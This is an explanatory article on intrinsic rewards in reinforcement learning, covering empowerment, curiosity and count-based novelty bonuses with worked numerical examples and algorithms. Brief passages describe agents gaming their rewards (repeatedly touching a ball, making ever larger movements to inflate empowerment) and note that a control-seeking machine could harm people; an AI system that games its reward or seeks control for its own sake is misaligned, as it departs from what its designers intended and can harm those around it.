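# Empowerment, Curiosity and Novelty as Motives for Agents Without a Task Reward

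## What does an agent learn from when it has no task reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. A designer normally chooses a task reward, or extrinsic reward, which represents a particular achievement such as winning a game or reaching a place on a map. Since about 1990 researchers have also built agents that learn from an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own observations, actions and predictions without reference to any task.

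Most work on agents without a task reward uses one of three signals. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. A curiosity bonus rewards it for encountering surprises, or for learning from them. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes, and an agent that maximises it seeks states from which it has many distinguishable options. Interest in these signals is partly practical, since task rewards are often too rare to learn from, and partly scientific, since infants and animals explore without obvious reward. Empowerment also raises a safety question, because a machine that gathers control for its own sake may harm someone in the process.

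### A world of five cells

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains the basics with a column of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the top. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells and can move up or down. The episode ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1, and no other move gives any reward.

The agent's state is the cell it occupies. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and this rule can be probabilistic, such as "in cell 3, go down nine times in ten". The environment's transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. Here they are all 0 or 1, so going down from cell 3 always leads to cell 4. On a slippery floor, the same action might lead to cell 4 with probability 0.8 and leave the agent in cell 3 with probability 0.2. An agent seldom knows these probabilities in advance. If it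 learns an estimate of them, that estimate is its world model.

Learning aims at the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, walking straight down earns a return of 1 from cell 4, 0.9 from cell 3 and 0.81 from cell 2. An agent in cell 3 that steps up before turning round gets 0.729, so the direct route is better. With γ = 0, the agent ignores rewards beyond the next step, so its direction matters only in cell 4. With γ = 1, a detour doesn't reduce the return, so up and down are equally good in cell 3. Murphy leaves the choice of γ to the designer, as part of specifying the desired behaviour.

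If we delete the reward in cell 5, every return is zero, so every policy is optimal, including pacing up and down forever and walking off either end. The algorithm still runs, but it has nothing to improve. An intrinsic reward supplies the numbers r₀, r₁, r₂ from a source other than the task, so standard learning methods can work as before.

### What makes a reward intrinsic

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires that the agent compute the reward only from what it observes during its lifetime, not from hidden properties of the environment. A running count of visits to each cell meets this requirement, but the reward in cell 5 does not, because someone outside the agent chose that cell. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, say that a good intrinsic measure should also apply to many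 bodies and sensors without external tuning, and respond to the particular body the agent has.

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan define an intrinsic reward as one that depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, whatever they mean. They use a child doing homework to distinguish intrinsic motives from internal ones. A child who works to avoid punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. One who works to get a good job years later has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves a separate outcome. Only the child who enjoys the problems has an intrinsic motive. By the same reasoning, a robot that rewards itself for a full battery generates the reward internally, but the reward isn't intrinsic because defining it requires knowing that one of the robot's sensors measures energy.

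Designers put intrinsic rewards to two different uses. One is to make the intrinsic reward the only reward. The other is to add it to a task reward as a bonus, usually with a weight:

r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

The bonus is useful when the task reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, because it keeps the agent moving until it finds a reward. But success with both signals is weaker evidence of what the bonus does alone. If the column were a thousand cells long and an agent with a novelty bonus learned to reach the bottom, the bonus would explain why it got there the first time, and the task reward would explain why it went back. Without the task reward, the agent might reach the bottom once and then stop seeking it out.

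The causes of failures in mixed experiments are just as hard to identify. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with an extra reward for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly and neglect the match. An extra reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the discounted change in a fixed score assigned to each state, but a designer has to build that property in. The cleanest test of a signal is therefore to make it the only reward. In experiments that train on the intrinsic reward first and add a task later, the first phase still counts as such a test.

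### Entropy and mutual information

Empowerment and several forms of curiosity borrow their units from information theory. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Ten equally likely outcomes come to about 3.32 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.)

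Take next a switch with two positions, X, and a lamp that is on or off, Y. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains once the position of the switch is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information between a switch and a lamp is the average number of bits an observer learns about the lamp by looking at the switch. If someone sets the switch by tossing a fair coin, this number depends on how the switch is wired to the lamp.

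| Wiring | Uncertainty about the lamp | Uncertainty left once the switch is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp follows the switch | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Lamp follows the switch nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Lamp goes on and off at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Lamp is always on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information between the switch and the lamp is high only when the lamp's state varies and depends reliably on the switch. The random lamp varies regardless of the switch, so an agent can be surprised by it without controlling it. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error will keep watching the random lamp indefinitely, a weakness known as the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for mutual information between its action and the lamp gets no reward from it.

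The figures depend on how people use the switch as well as on the wiring. If nobody ever moves a working switch, the lamp never changes and the mutual information is zero. Empowerment avoids this problem by taking the maximum mutual information over all possible ways of choosing actions, so a working switch still counts for one bit even if nobody touches it. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent only calculates what it could do and does not have to do it.

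Mutual information is symmetric, so observing a lamp provides as much information about its switch as observing the switch provides about the lamp. Mutual information between an action and a state can therefore be high even when the action doesn't influence the state. Belikov describes an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its action reveals which room it is in, so the mutual information between action and *current* state is high, though the action hasn't changed that state. Measuring control requires fixing the current state and calculating the mutual information between the action and later states.

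### Two lines of descent

The psychology behind these signals goes back to the 1950s, when the leading theory explained behaviour by drives, bodily deficits such as hunger that an animal acts to reduce. Some psychologists added drives to explore and to manipulate. In 1959 Robert White objected that exploration does not work like hunger, because it does not correct a bodily disturbance. He proposed a motive for effectance, which means having an effect on one's surroundings. Daniel Berlyne observed that the most rewarding situations have an intermediate level of novelty. In 1965 he traced curiosity to properties such as surprise, incongruity and complexity, which all involve comparing one piece of information with another, and he noted that information theory could express them.

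Animal experiments since then have made the old drive theory look incomplete. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which rats preferred exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food, and monkeys gave up reward for information that brought no reward. The review concludes that food and water are means to an intrinsic objective. That is a bold reading, because the same behaviour fits a theory in which exploration helps animals get food later. Salge and colleagues offer a way to hold both views, in which curiosity may be the immediate cause of a behaviour while evolutionary fitness remains the ultimate cause.

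Computer scientists took up Berlyne's line of work before White's. According to *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Richard Sutton used an intrinsic reward for recency in 1990. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber described agents that earn reward when their predictions improve. Such an agent gets no lasting reward from pure noise, because its predictions of noise cannot improve. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv gave White's concern with effects a mathematical form, which they called empowerment. They described it as "how much control or influence" an agent has, as quoted in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025). Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, add that the agent must also be able to sense its influence, so a switch that works a lamp in a room the agent never sees adds nothing to its empowerment.

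By 2007, researchers had proposed many signals but had no common way to classify them. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) argued that the psychological theories were sometimes inconsistent and not precise enough to implement, and they set out a typology of computational approaches. Its lasting contribution is the distinction between knowledge-based motives, which concern what the agent knows or can predict about the world, and competence-based motives, which concern what it can do.

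Curiosity and novelty both fall on the knowledge side, but they differ. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) distinguishes signals that compare an observation with memory from signals that compare it with a prediction. If an agent enters cell 5 for the first time, having correctly predicted that it would arrive there, the observation is novel but not surprising. A lamp that the agent has watched flicker unpredictably for a week is familiar but still surprising.

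Empowerment is harder to classify. Murphy lists it under competence. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in the later of their two papers, put it among the knowledge-based models and reserve "competence" for agents that set their own goals and measure how well they achieve them. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) also puts it under knowledge, on the grounds that an agent's knowledge of its environment includes knowing what it can control.

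Murphy's placing of empowerment is more useful for comparing behaviour, because empowerment ranks states by what the agent could do from them. Salge and colleagues explain that curiosity-type motives compare new information with old along the path the agent has travelled, whereas empowerment is calculated from the paths open from the present state and needs no history. Empowerment can therefore still distinguish good states from bad when there is nothing left to learn. The 2026 review also finds that, in the approximate formulas, empowerment favours actions with predictable consequences, while the pursuit of information favours surprising transitions.

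### The same cells with different rewards

In the five-cell example, the agent's behavior depends on which reward replaces the task reward. Suppose cell 5 no longer gives a reward and the agent is rewarded for one-step empowerment instead. Empowerment is one bit in each middle cell, where the agent's two actions lead to two different places, and zero in cells 1 and 5, where its actions make no difference. The agent therefore learns to stay in the middle cells and avoids cell 5, which the original task rewarded it for reaching. An agent with a novelty bonus visits both ends because at first it has seen neither. An agent rewarded for prediction error has a reason to try each move until it can predict them all. The reward is then zero everywhere, and any policy is again as good as any other.

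The learning algorithm and the environment are the same in all of these cases. A task reward, when there is one, can outweigh a badly chosen bonus and draw the agent back to what the designer wanted. Without a task reward, the intrinsic signal alone determines what the agent tries to bring about, so an agent that spends its whole life in the middle cells has fully succeeded by the only measure used in its training.

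## How is empowerment defined and computed?

In the five-cell column, a middle cell has one bit of empowerment because the agent's two actions lead to two different places. Most environments need a more general measure, since actions can have uncertain results and several actions can have the same result. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used channel capacity, a measure from communications engineering. A channel turns an input into an output, sometimes with errors, and its capacity is the maximum mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the inputs. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel whose input is the agent's actions and whose output is the state it later observes.

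### The n-step definition

For a horizon of n steps, the empowerment of a state s is

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

Here A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of n actions that starts in s, Sₙ is the state after the last action, and p assigns a probability to every sequence. The definition treats each sequence as a single action, so an agent with five actions has 25 sequences at a horizon of two and 125 at a horizon of three. In this original version, the agent commits to a sequence in advance and does not react to what happens on the way, which engineers call open-loop control.

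Suppose the agent picks an action sequence at random according to p and carries it out, and an observer who knows s and p sees only the final state. The mutual information is the average number of bits the observer learns about the sequence, and the empowerment of s is the highest value of this average over all choices of p.

According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), the best p is only a device for scoring s and does not determine what the agent does. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) turn scores into behaviour with the simplest rule, by having the agent take the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment one step later. They add that a designer could instead use each state's score as its reward and apply any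 standard learning algorithm, which would let the agent give up some empowerment now for more later.

### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one final state. Knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about that state, so H(Sₙ|A₁…Aₙ) is zero and the mutual information equals H(Sₙ), the entropy of the final state. This entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, which the agent can always achieve by picking one sequence for each reachable state and using those sequences equally often. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

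An agent on a large grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. A move into a wall leaves it in place. Away from the walls, it can reach five cells in one step, including its own, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls, so it can reach only three cells.

| Starting cell | Horizon | Reachable cells | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
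| Open area | 1 step | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 1 step | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Open area | 2 steps | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 2 steps | 6 | 2.58 bits |

From the open cell, the 25 two-step sequences lead to only 13 cells. Five of them end where they began, since the agent can stay twice or go out and back in any of four directions, while only one ends two cells straight up. If the agent picked all 25 equally often, it would finish on its starting cell a fifth of the time, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits, below the maximum of 3.70. Mohamed and Rezende derive a correction that gives each sequence a probability inversely proportional to the number of sequences that end in the same state, so the five that return to the start have the same total probability as the one that ends two cells up.

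Now suppose one cell of the grid contains a spinning plate that throws the agent onto one of five cells at random, whatever action the agent takes. The entropy of the agent's next state is still 2.32 bits, but its empowerment is zero because, as with the lamp that goes on and off at random, its actions have no influence on the result.

### Choosing the horizon and the sensors

The formula doesn't depend on a task, but a designer still has to choose the horizon n, which affects which states score well. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a sealed three-by-three room scores 2.32 bits, the same as an agent in an open field. With a horizon of two, the agent scores log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits in the room and 3.70 in the field. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map from Klyubin's first experiments, a ten-by-ten maze with a horizon of five, in which the cells score from 3.46 to 5.52 bits.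 These scores correspond to 11 and about 46 reachable cells, compared with 61 on a grid without walls.

A very long horizon removes these differences. With 100 steps, the agent can reach all 100 cells of that maze from any starting cell, so every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one. A similar problem arises at any horizon if the agent senses its entire history of actions, because it can then tell every action sequence apart and every state gets the maximum score. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do and perceive everything finds no place better than another.

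Empowerment also depends on what the agent senses, through Sₙ. In another of Klyubin's experiments, the grid contained a box that the agent could push. When the agent sensed only its own position, all cells had the same empowerment, as if the box did not exist. When it also sensed the box's position, empowerment rose near the box, because the agent could now distinguish between paths that ended in the same cell but left the box in different places. The agent's physical abilities were the same in both cases. A designer who chooses the sensors therefore partly decides what an empowerment-seeking agent will try to stay near, even without choosing a goal.

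### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Counting reachable states doesn't work when some outcomes are less certain than others, because an action that reaches a state one time in ten gives little control over it. The standard method is then the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts with a guess at the best action distribution p and repeatedly improves it.

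Suppose an agent can wait or jump. Waiting always leads to state 1, while jumping leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. If the agent chooses each action half the time, it ends in state 2 a quarter of the time, and the entropy of its final state is 0.811 bits. Once the action is known, the remaining uncertainty is zero for waiting and one bit for jumping, or 0.5 bits on average. The mutual information between the action and the final state is the difference, 0.311 bits.

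Each round of the algorithm begins by asking how much the results of an action stand out from the results of the current mixture:

d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

For waiting, d(a) is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. For jumping, it is half of log₂(0.5/0.75) plus half of log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.208 bits. The algorithm then multiplies the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a) and rescales the results to sum to one. The factor is 1.333 for waiting and 1.155 for jumping, so the probability of jumping falls from 0.5 to 0.464. The next round repeats the calculation with the new mixture.

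| Round | Probability of jumping | d(wait) | d(jump) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 bits |
| 4 | 0.416 | 0.336 | 0.301 | 0.322 bits |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

At the limit, both actions are equally informative, so shifting probability between them would gain nothing. Jumping is the agent's only way to reach state 2, but the result is unreliable, so the agent jumps 40% of the time rather than half. In practice, a program stops when a round changes the answer by less than a small threshold. Salge and colleagues note that it must also start with a positive probability for every action, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied.

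The optimisation gains only 0.011 bits over the uniform mixture here, but it can gain much more in other cases. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) give an example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* where an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. The uniform mixture gives about 0.05 nats, or 0.08 bits, as if the agent had almost no choice. The best mixture uses the last action half the time and gives one bit.

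They also study a small environment with a trap over longer horizons. In one of its three states, the two actions lead to different places, but most long action sequences end in the trap. At a horizon of five, the uniform mixture gives 1.14 effective choices, while the maximum still gives two. Averaging uniformly over sequences undervalues a state when many of them end in the trap, and taking the maximum avoids this error.

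The algorithm is quick for small problems. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses it on a grid of four rooms with up to nine actions per cell and a horizon of five, where it usually converges in three or four rounds.

### Having control and exercising it

In the jumping example, the uniform mixture gives the agent 0.311 bits of control, while the best choice would give it the full capacity of 0.322 bits. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the amount a particular policy achieves effective empowerment and the amount available potential empowerment. The gap can be much larger. An agent that always stays put in the middle of the open grid has an effective empowerment of zero and a potential empowerment of 2.32 bits.

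Potential and effective empowerment lead to opposite behaviour when a designer uses them as rewards. Ji and colleagues describe a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. If the reward is the potential empowerment of each state the robot occupies, the robot climbs to the summit, where it could take any trail, and stays there. If the reward is effective empowerment, the robot learns a set of skills that each take it down a different trail, so that an observer at the bottom can tell which skill it used.

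Their definitions differ from the original in two respects. The input to the channel is a skill, meaning a policy selected by a code z, and the agent following it may react to what it observes. The output is the state at a random stopping time, which the discount factor γ controls in place of a fixed n. With γ = 0.95, the agent's influence counts 19 steps ahead on average. Effective empowerment is then

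E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z ; S₊ | s₀)

for one particular policy π, where S₊ is the state at the stopping time. Potential empowerment is the highest value of this quantity over all such policies and all ways of choosing skills. A trained set of skills therefore gives a lower estimate of what is possible from the state where it starts.

The distinction is older than these names. Philippe Capdepuy wrote of "actualized" empowerment in a 2011 thesis, and Belikov calls the same idea on-policy empowerment. Researchers have not always distinguished the two quantities. Ji and colleagues observe that methods for learning skills maximise effective empowerment even when researchers write about empowerment in general, and they know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional continuous environments. Most evidence about agents rewarded for "empowerment" is therefore about agents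 that exercise control.

Belikov describes an agent whose reward at every step is the mutual information between its action and the next state. The agent can increase this reward both by varying its actions where it is and by moving to a place where varied actions have more distinct results.

### Guessing the action from its result

Blahut-Arimoto requires the probability of every result of every sequence, and it has to go through all of them. This is hopeless for an agent with a camera, since a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values. Mohamed and Rezende replaced the calculation with something a neural network can learn. Their starting point is the symmetry of mutual information, which allows the same quantity to be written from the side of the actions:

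I(A ; S′ | s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′, s)

A is the whole action sequence and S′ is the final state. The first term is easy to compute because the agent chooses its own actions and knows the probability of each sequence. The second term is the uncertainty about the actions that remains once the final state is known. Computing it requires p(a|s′, s), the true probability that the agent took sequence a given that it started in s and ended in s′, which the agent does not know.

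The solution is to train a model q(a|s′, s) that guesses the actions from the result, and to use its guesses in place of the true probabilities. For any such model,

H(A|S′, s) = −E[log q(a|s′, s)] − D

where E is the average over the agent's experience and D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the guesses. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Dropping D can therefore only overstate the remaining uncertainty, which means it can only understate the mutual information:

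I(A ; S′ | s) ≥ H(A|s) + E[log q(a|s′, s)]

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the mutual information. It is called "variational" because one can vary a function in it, here q, to tighten it. The bound equals the mutual information if and only if q's guesses match the true probabilities.

The waiting and jumping example shows the size of the error when the environment and the agent's behaviour stay fixed and only the guesser changes. With the best mixture, the entropy of the actions is 0.971 bits. A perfect guesser assigns probability 1 to jumping in state 2 and 3/4 to waiting in state 1, which gives the correct value of 0.322 bits. If the guesser is right about state 2 but gives even odds in state 1, the bound falls to 0.171 bits. If it gives even odds in both states, the bound is −0.029 bits, even though the true quantity can't be negative.

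Training alternates between the two parts of the bound, the guesser and the mixture of action sequences. The guesser is trained on records of the agent's starting state, actions and final state. The mixture then shifts towards sequences that the guesser can identify, which are the ones with distinctive results. Another network learns to estimate empowerment directly from the starting state, so scoring a new state takes a single calculation. The method uses the results of actions only in an average over experience, so the agent can sample them by acting and does not need a world model.

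Mohamed and Rezende checked their method against Blahut-Arimoto in rooms of at most 400 states, with a horizon of five. Their method received only images of the rooms. Both methods put the highest empowerment at the centres of a large room and a cross-shaped room, and near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room case, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90. This is good evidence that the bound can rank states correctly in small, unchanging rooms. They also applied the method to mazes with flowing lava and to a chase by a predator, where nobody could calculate exact values for comparison.

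### From action sequences to skills

An agent that commits to a sequence of actions in advance can seem to have little empowerment in places where an agent that observes its state between actions would have much more. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) demonstrate this in *Variational Intrinsic Control* with a grid in which a safe, narrow corridor opens onto a square patterned like a chessboard. On half of the square's cells, only left and right are safe moves, and on the other half, only up and down are. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap from which it rarely escapes. Moves also fail at random, so an agent that doesn't observe its position soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on.

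A fixed sequence of actions almost always ends in the trap, and a longer sequence is more likely to end there. Gregor and colleagues calculated the original measure exactly for horizons from one to six. They found that empowerment in the square was low and fell as the horizon grew, so an agent guided by this measure would stay in the corridor. An agent that looks before each move can go anywhere in the square, and their method learned to do so. Salge and colleagues had expected that reacting to observations would make little difference in most scenarios. The chessboard is an artificial case designed to make the difference large, but many real activities share its structure, such as driving across a town, which nobody could do by fixing every turn of the wheel beforehand.

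Gregor and colleagues therefore replaced the action sequence with a skill, which they call an option. The agent draws a code z at the start, follows the policy that belongs to it, and stops in some final state. Their objective is the mutual information between the code and the final state, and they bound it with a model that guesses the code:

I(Z ; S_f | s₀) ≥ E[log q(z | s₀, s_f) − log p(z | s₀)]

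The expression inside the brackets is also the agent's reward at the end of each attempt. Suppose the agent has three skills, two of which always lead to the same place, while the third leads somewhere else. The guesser can't distinguish the first two, so each gets a smaller reward than the third. The agent has only two distinct options, and the best mixture picks the third skill half the time.

In the basic experiment, the agent had 30 skills on a grid where a random push followed each step with probability 0.2. It drew each skill with equal probability, so p was 1/30 and the reward was log₂ 30 + log₂ q. A skill that the guesser identifies with certainty earns 4.91 bits, and one that it can't distinguish from the others earns nothing. A confident wrong guess makes the reward strongly negative. After training, each skill took the agent to a different small region of the grid.

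*IR-VIC* (2019), a later version, keeps the probabilities of the skills fixed, as many methods do. The agent then can't change how often it uses each skill and can raise its reward only by making skills easier to tell apart. Ji and colleagues prove that this restriction loses nothing in principle if the space of codes is continuous, because the policy can assign more codes to a useful behaviour. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) argues that in practice, if the probabilities never depend on the state, nothing in training favours the skills that suit the present situation, and the agent can't learn to combine skills sensibly into longer plans.

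*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) describes DIAYN (Diversity Is All You Need) as rewarding the agent for codes that an observer could guess from every state along the way, instead of from the final state alone. DIAYN also encourages randomness in the agent's actions and penalises skills that differ in their actions but not in the states they produce. It would count two skills that reach the same cell by different routes as distinct, whereas the method of Gregor and colleagues would count them as one.

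### When reacting looks like controlling

Measuring control becomes harder once the agent can react, because information may flow from the world into the actions as well as from the actions into the world. Belikov describes a dealer who stacks random red and black cards on a table while a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. The robot has no influence over the cards, but anyone can reconstruct every wave from the final stack, so the mutual information between the robot's actions and the final state is one bit per card.

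The original definition avoids this error because the agent fixes its action sequence before it observes anything. Skills avoid it too, because the agent draws the skill's code at the start and the cards can't depend on that code. A method needs a correction if it lets the agent react but still compares whole action sequences with final states. Belikov's correction counts only the randomness that each action has beyond what the agent has already observed. A robot that copies the cards has no such randomness, so it scores zero. The corrected quantity is no longer a mutual information, though, and can be negative. If the dealer removes each card after showing it, the final state holds no trace of a copied wave, and the wave lowers the robot's score by one bit.

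*Goal Revelation* uses directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. At each step, this measure adds only the information that the actions so far provide about the new state beyond what the earlier states provide. The copying robot again scores zero. The measure covers the whole path instead of its last state, and it can't exceed the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions. On the open grid, a two-step path reveals both actions, so the agent reaches the maximum of 4.64 bits, compared with 3.70 for the final cell alone. Values for the whole path and for the final state are therefore not comparable, even for the same agent in the same cell.

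### Why one step is not enough

Measuring empowerment one step at a time and adding up the results would be the way to avoid long sequences that takes the least computation, but it can miss effects that depend on a combination of actions. Belikov shows this with a device on which the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. The display shows 0 until the end, then shows 1 if the two choices were different and 0 if they were the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR).

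The first choice doesn't change the display at the next step, so its one-step mutual information is zero. If the agent made that choice by tossing a coin and doesn't remember it, the final display is equally likely to show 0 or 1 whatever the agent chooses next, so the second choice also has zero mutual information with the result. The one-step values add up to zero, but the two-step empowerment is one bit, because an agent that plans both choices together can determine the final display. An agent that remembered its first choice could determine the result with the second, but the first choice would still appear worthless when the agent made it.

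Many useful actions have a delayed benefit. Picking up a key achieves little until the agent reaches the door, and empowerment computed over a short horizon does not count it unless the agent's observation includes the key.

The computation needed grows quickly with the horizon. Five actions produce 3,125 sequences at a horizon of five and about 9.8 million at a horizon of ten. Blahut-Arimoto with sampled results compares every sequence with every other, so according to Jung and colleagues its computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too slow for a robot that has to compute empowerment while it moves. One shortcut that Salge and colleagues describe keeps only the few sequences that contribute most to the empowerment of a state, and extends those from where they end. This makes longer plans feasible, but it may drop a valuable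 sequence early if its first action looks unpromising, as the first choice on the XOR device does.

When a neural network predicts a sequence one action at a time, computation grows linearly with the sequence's length instead of exponentially, but there is no guarantee about the size of the error.

### Infinite control

Continuous actions cause a different problem, because they can make empowerment infinite even when the agent controls only one joint. If a motor can turn by any angle, and it turns exactly as far as the agent commands and a sensor reads the angle exactly, a single action can carry unlimited information. The agent could encode a message of any length in the decimal places of the angle.

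Noise makes the number finite. Suppose the next state equals the action plus random noise, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The mutual information is then

I(A ; S′) = ½ log₂(1 + variance of action / variance of noise)

If the variance of the action is 100 times that of the noise, the agent has 3.33 bits of empowerment. At a ratio of 10,000 it has 6.64 bits, and empowerment has no upper limit as the ratio grows. Belikov points out that a learning agent can exploit this by making ever larger movements, which earns reward without giving it any new ability. Designers prevent this by limiting the range of the actions. Mohamed and Rezende similarly restrict the entropy of the action distribution, because the variances in their bound can otherwise grow indefinitely.

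A related failure occurs in simulated physics even when there are few actions. If a pendulum has three possible pushes and no noise, each push leads to a slightly different position, and an exact sensor can always tell them apart. Every state then scores log₂ 3 bits, even if the three positions differ by only a billionth of a degree. Jung and colleagues therefore add a small amount of random noise to their simulations, which they interpret as the limited precision of real sensors or motors. The noise determines how large a difference must be to count. In the formula above, halving the noise's standard deviation adds about one bit when the noise is small, so a figure in bits from a continuous environment means little without the noise level.

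Salge and colleagues note that even with noise, no general algorithm computes the exact capacity of a continuous channel. Jung and colleagues estimate it by averaging over random samples from a learned world model. To look several steps ahead, they feed the model's average prediction back into it and ignore the uncertainty of the earlier steps. They acknowledge that this tends to understate the spread of the results, but consider the error negligible for their horizons of three to five steps. The error would matter more over longer horizons, because understating the noise overstates an agent's control.

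### Errors from the guesser

A lower bound on empowerment usually underestimates some states more than others, because the guesser is accurate where the agent has practised and poor where it has not. Because the gap varies, the bound can rank states incorrectly, and the agent then prefers familiar states whatever their true empowerment.

With skills, this preference discourages exploration. When the agent with 30 skills enters a cell for the first time, the guesser has no data linking that cell to a skill. If it gives every skill equal probability, the reward is zero, and if it favours the wrong skill, the reward is negative. A familiar cell that clearly belongs to one skill still gives a reward of 4.91 bits. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* says the main problem Gregor and colleagues reported was that the log q term penalises the agent for discovering states. Raising the probability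 of less common skills should offset the penalty, but in practice it did not with neural networks, and the reward stayed noisy and made training unstable.

Gregor and colleagues proposed a second algorithm, partly to scale better, that uses the agent's path as the skill instead of a separate code. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) shows that this version's reward is biased in environments with random outcomes, so training can settle on a set of skills with less than the maximum empowerment. More training does not correct this, because the agent is already maximising the reward it receives.

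Some researchers estimate mutual information by training a network to pick, from several candidates, the result that actually followed a given state and action. The best-known estimate of this type, InfoNCE, can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, so with 256 candidates it is at most 8 bits, however much control the agent has.

The source of the wrong answers also matters. Programs often take them from unrelated moments in the agent's life because those are easy to collect. Belikov shows that the network then measures how well the state and action *together* predict the result. For example, if an agent is locked in a cupboard where no action has any effect, its next state is easy to pick out from a list of places elsewhere in the house, so the agent receives a high score even though its empowerment is zero. Correcting this requires wrong answers that could have followed from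 the same starting state, which the agent can obtain only by returning to that state many times or by simulating it with a world model.

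## How do curiosity and novelty bonuses work?

Unlike empowerment, novelty and curiosity bonuses depend on what the agent has already experienced. The bonus for a state usually shrinks with each visit, which pushes the agent towards less familiar states but also means that the reward eventually runs out.

### Counting visits

In a small world, a program can keep a count N(s) of the agent's visits to each state and pay a bonus of

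r(s) = β / √N(s)

With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the margin of error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus reflects how wrong the agent's estimates about a state could still be. A bonus of 1/N would fall to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus that shrinks this fast can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too early.

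Exact counts are useless with camera images. Two views of the same room in a video game seldom match pixel for pixel, so almost every image is a first visit and almost every state looks equally new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model. This is a program that assigns each image a probability based on the images it has seen so far, and it gives similar images similar probabilities. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability just after the model has trained on it once. If these were ordinary frequencies, N sightings among n images would give

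ρ = N / n and ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose training the model once more on an image raises that image's probability from 0.02 to 0.03. The pseudo-count is then 1.94 and the bonus is 0.72. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the image counts as familiar because the extra training hardly changed the model. The pseudo-count is then 196 and the bonus is 0.07.

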